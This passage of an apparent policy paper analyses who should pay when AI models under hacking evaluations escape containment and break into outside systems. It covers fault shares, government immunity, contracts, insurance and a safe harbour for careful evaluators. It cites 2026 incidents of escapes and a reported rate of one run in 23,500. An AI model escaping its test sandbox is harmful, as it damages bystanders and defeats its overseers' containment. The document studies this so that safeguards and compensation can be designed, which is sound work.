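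A developer could try to avoid liability by moving its tests into a separate subsidiary with few assets. Courts rarely disregard the separation between companies, so a victim would want to sue the parent for its own carelessness as well. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged violations. Such penalties do not compensate Hugging Face.

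A public institute that acts as evaluator may be immune from some claims. The US government accepts liability for much ordinary carelessness by its staff, but not for decisions that involve policy judgment. An American institute that forgot to close its network might therefore have to pay, while one that opened the network on purpose for a realistic test might not, even though the deliberate choice was more dangerous. An American company might have to sue AISI in Britain, because US courts hear few claims over what foreign governments do abroad.

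If the institute is immune, Illinois would divide the institute's 60% share among the other defendants. Utah does this only when immune parties have less than 40% of the fault, so there the company would lose $600,000. A government that claims immunity for such tests ought to compensate bystanders voluntarily.

The law doesn't usually lower the standard of care because someone worked for free, so an unpaid student who wrote the task is as careless as a paid author who made the same mistake. A federal statute protects volunteers for non-profit organisations and public bodies from some claims, but it probably doesn't cover a student who publishes a benchmark alone. In theory, joint and several liability would let the company demand $1,000,000 from a student who was 10% at fault. A sensible claimant would not pursue the student, but a developer seeking contribution might threaten to do so in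 negotiations.

The student should owe no more than the 10% share, whatever happens to the others. If the student cannot pay it, the evaluator and developer would divide that $100,000 in proportion to their fault, bringing their totals to about $667,000 and $333,000. Ability to pay is a reasonable basis for this shift because they profit from the test and can insure against accidents.

Suppose the author supplied the benchmark with the network blocked and the evaluator removed the block. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that a developer's liability should fall when somebody further down the supply chain removes its safety guardrails. By the same reasoning, the author's share might fall from 10% to 2% and the evaluator's rise to 68%, because the shared name, though still a mistake, would have harmed nobody with the block in place. The author's share should fall less if the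 task could not run with the network blocked, because every user would then have to remove the block.

This reasoning does not reduce the developer's responsibility, because the developer itself disabled the model's safeguards. If an outside evaluator had removed them without permission, the developer would be much less responsible.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can set in advance how the developer and evaluator will split any damages. Testing firms would probably want a cap on their liability, as suppliers of technical services often do. Suppose the contract caps what the evaluator owes the developer at the evaluator's $100,000 fee. If the harmed company collects $1,000,000 from the developer, the developer can recover $100,000 from the evaluator and $100,000 from the author, and bears the other $800,000 itself. That gives the developer a strong reason to check the evaluator's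 network. But the company can still sue the evaluator for the full amount, so a small evaluator also needs an indemnity or insurance.

OpenAI's August announcement that it would review its terms for outside testing does not mention compensation, indemnities or insurance. A good contract would include all three. It would also require the developer to disclose earlier escapes by the same model, and it would specify who keeps the logs, which both sides will need if they dispute their shares of responsibility.

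Anthropic planned its repairs as if it alone were responsible. It attributes that choice to a culture of blameless reviews, in which staff look for causes without assigning fault. Planning this way is a sound way to prevent accidents, because a party that assumes nobody else will catch a mistake has to check everything. But it doesn't show who should pay compensation, because a blameless review leaves out the comparison of fault that a court has to make.

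Evaluators may check less if they expect the developer to check everything. A developer that inspects an evaluator's network also gains influence over an organization that is supposed to judge its model independently. Contracts should therefore let the developer insist on containment but give it no say over which tasks the evaluator sets or what the evaluator publishes about the results.

Insurance deals best with insolvency, because the insurer can pay when the evaluator cannot. It can also reward care through lower premiums. In the earlier illustration, the expected loss from 10,000 runs was $213,000, or about $21,000 with a $50,000 network check. If an insurer added 40% for its costs and profit, the premium would be about $298,000 without the check and $30,000 with it, so spending $50,000 on the check would save the evaluator about $268,000 in premiums.

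Insurers may find hacking tests hard to price, since accident rates vary greatly between tests and claims would arrive together when several developers share a supplier. Evaluators should check whether their existing policies cover harm to outsiders, because cyber policies mainly cover attacks on the policyholder, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability cover.

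### Would liability drive out independent evaluators?

An evaluator might decide that the work is not worth the risk. If a testing firm makes $10,000 profit on each contract, paying $600,000 for one accident would cost it the profit from 60 contracts. If evaluators stopped doing this work, developers would do more of their own testing, and the public would lose an outside check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the benefits of independent assessment, including early warning of safety problems and evidence that investors, customers and government agencies can rely on when a developer says its model is safe.

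The average cost is lower than this comparison suggests. Anthropic's first search found that about one run in 23,500 broke into a real system. If a contract involves 100 runs, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 235, so a $600,000 loss averages roughly $2,550 per contract. A commercial firm could add that to its price, unlike a non-profit that charges nothing. Even a profitable small firm might not survive a year in which it had to cover the full $600,000.

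The objection also has less force against negligence than against strict liability, because a careful evaluator owes nothing in negligence. What a careful evaluator has to fear is a court deciding with hindsight that its care was not enough, or making it pay for others under joint and several liability. A safe harbour would reduce that fear by protecting from liability anyone who follows specified precautions. (Researchers also use the term for a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its public models in good faith, but such a promise does not affect bystanders.)

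*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies for harm by AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and the "net" is compensation for victims without deciding who was at fault. A safe harbour for evaluators would be a carrot. It could require evaluators to meet the four conditions in the proposed licence terms: isolation, monitoring, stopping and notice.

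Following a recognised safety standard is already evidence that an evaluator took care, but it usually does not settle whether the evaluator is liable. A safe harbour would settle that question, and an evaluator needs the answer before it signs a contract.

None of the evaluators in the 2026 incidents would have qualified for the safe harbour, because each failed at least one of these conditions. The victims would therefore have lost nothing if it had existed, and a university group or non-profit that took the precautions could have worked with much less risk.

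A victim of a careful evaluator would still need compensation. If the developer in the invented case had been careless and the evaluator had qualified, joint and several liability would let the company collect its whole loss from the developer. If everyone had been careful, the company would need either a rule that makes commercial developers pay even when they are not at fault, or a fund to which they all contribute. The American vaccine compensation programme is a possible model for such a fund. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for hacking tests would need to require somewhat stricter proof of causation, because otherwise companies could blame an AI test for any break-in they could not explain.

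Whoever writes the conditions for a safe harbour could make them too easy to meet. Developers know the most about containment but would benefit from a low standard, so a public body should make the final decision. It should also review the conditions at least once a year and after every serious escape. AISI first accepted open internet access when it was testing earlier models, and a safe harbour written then might have kept protecting the practice after stronger models had made it dangerous.
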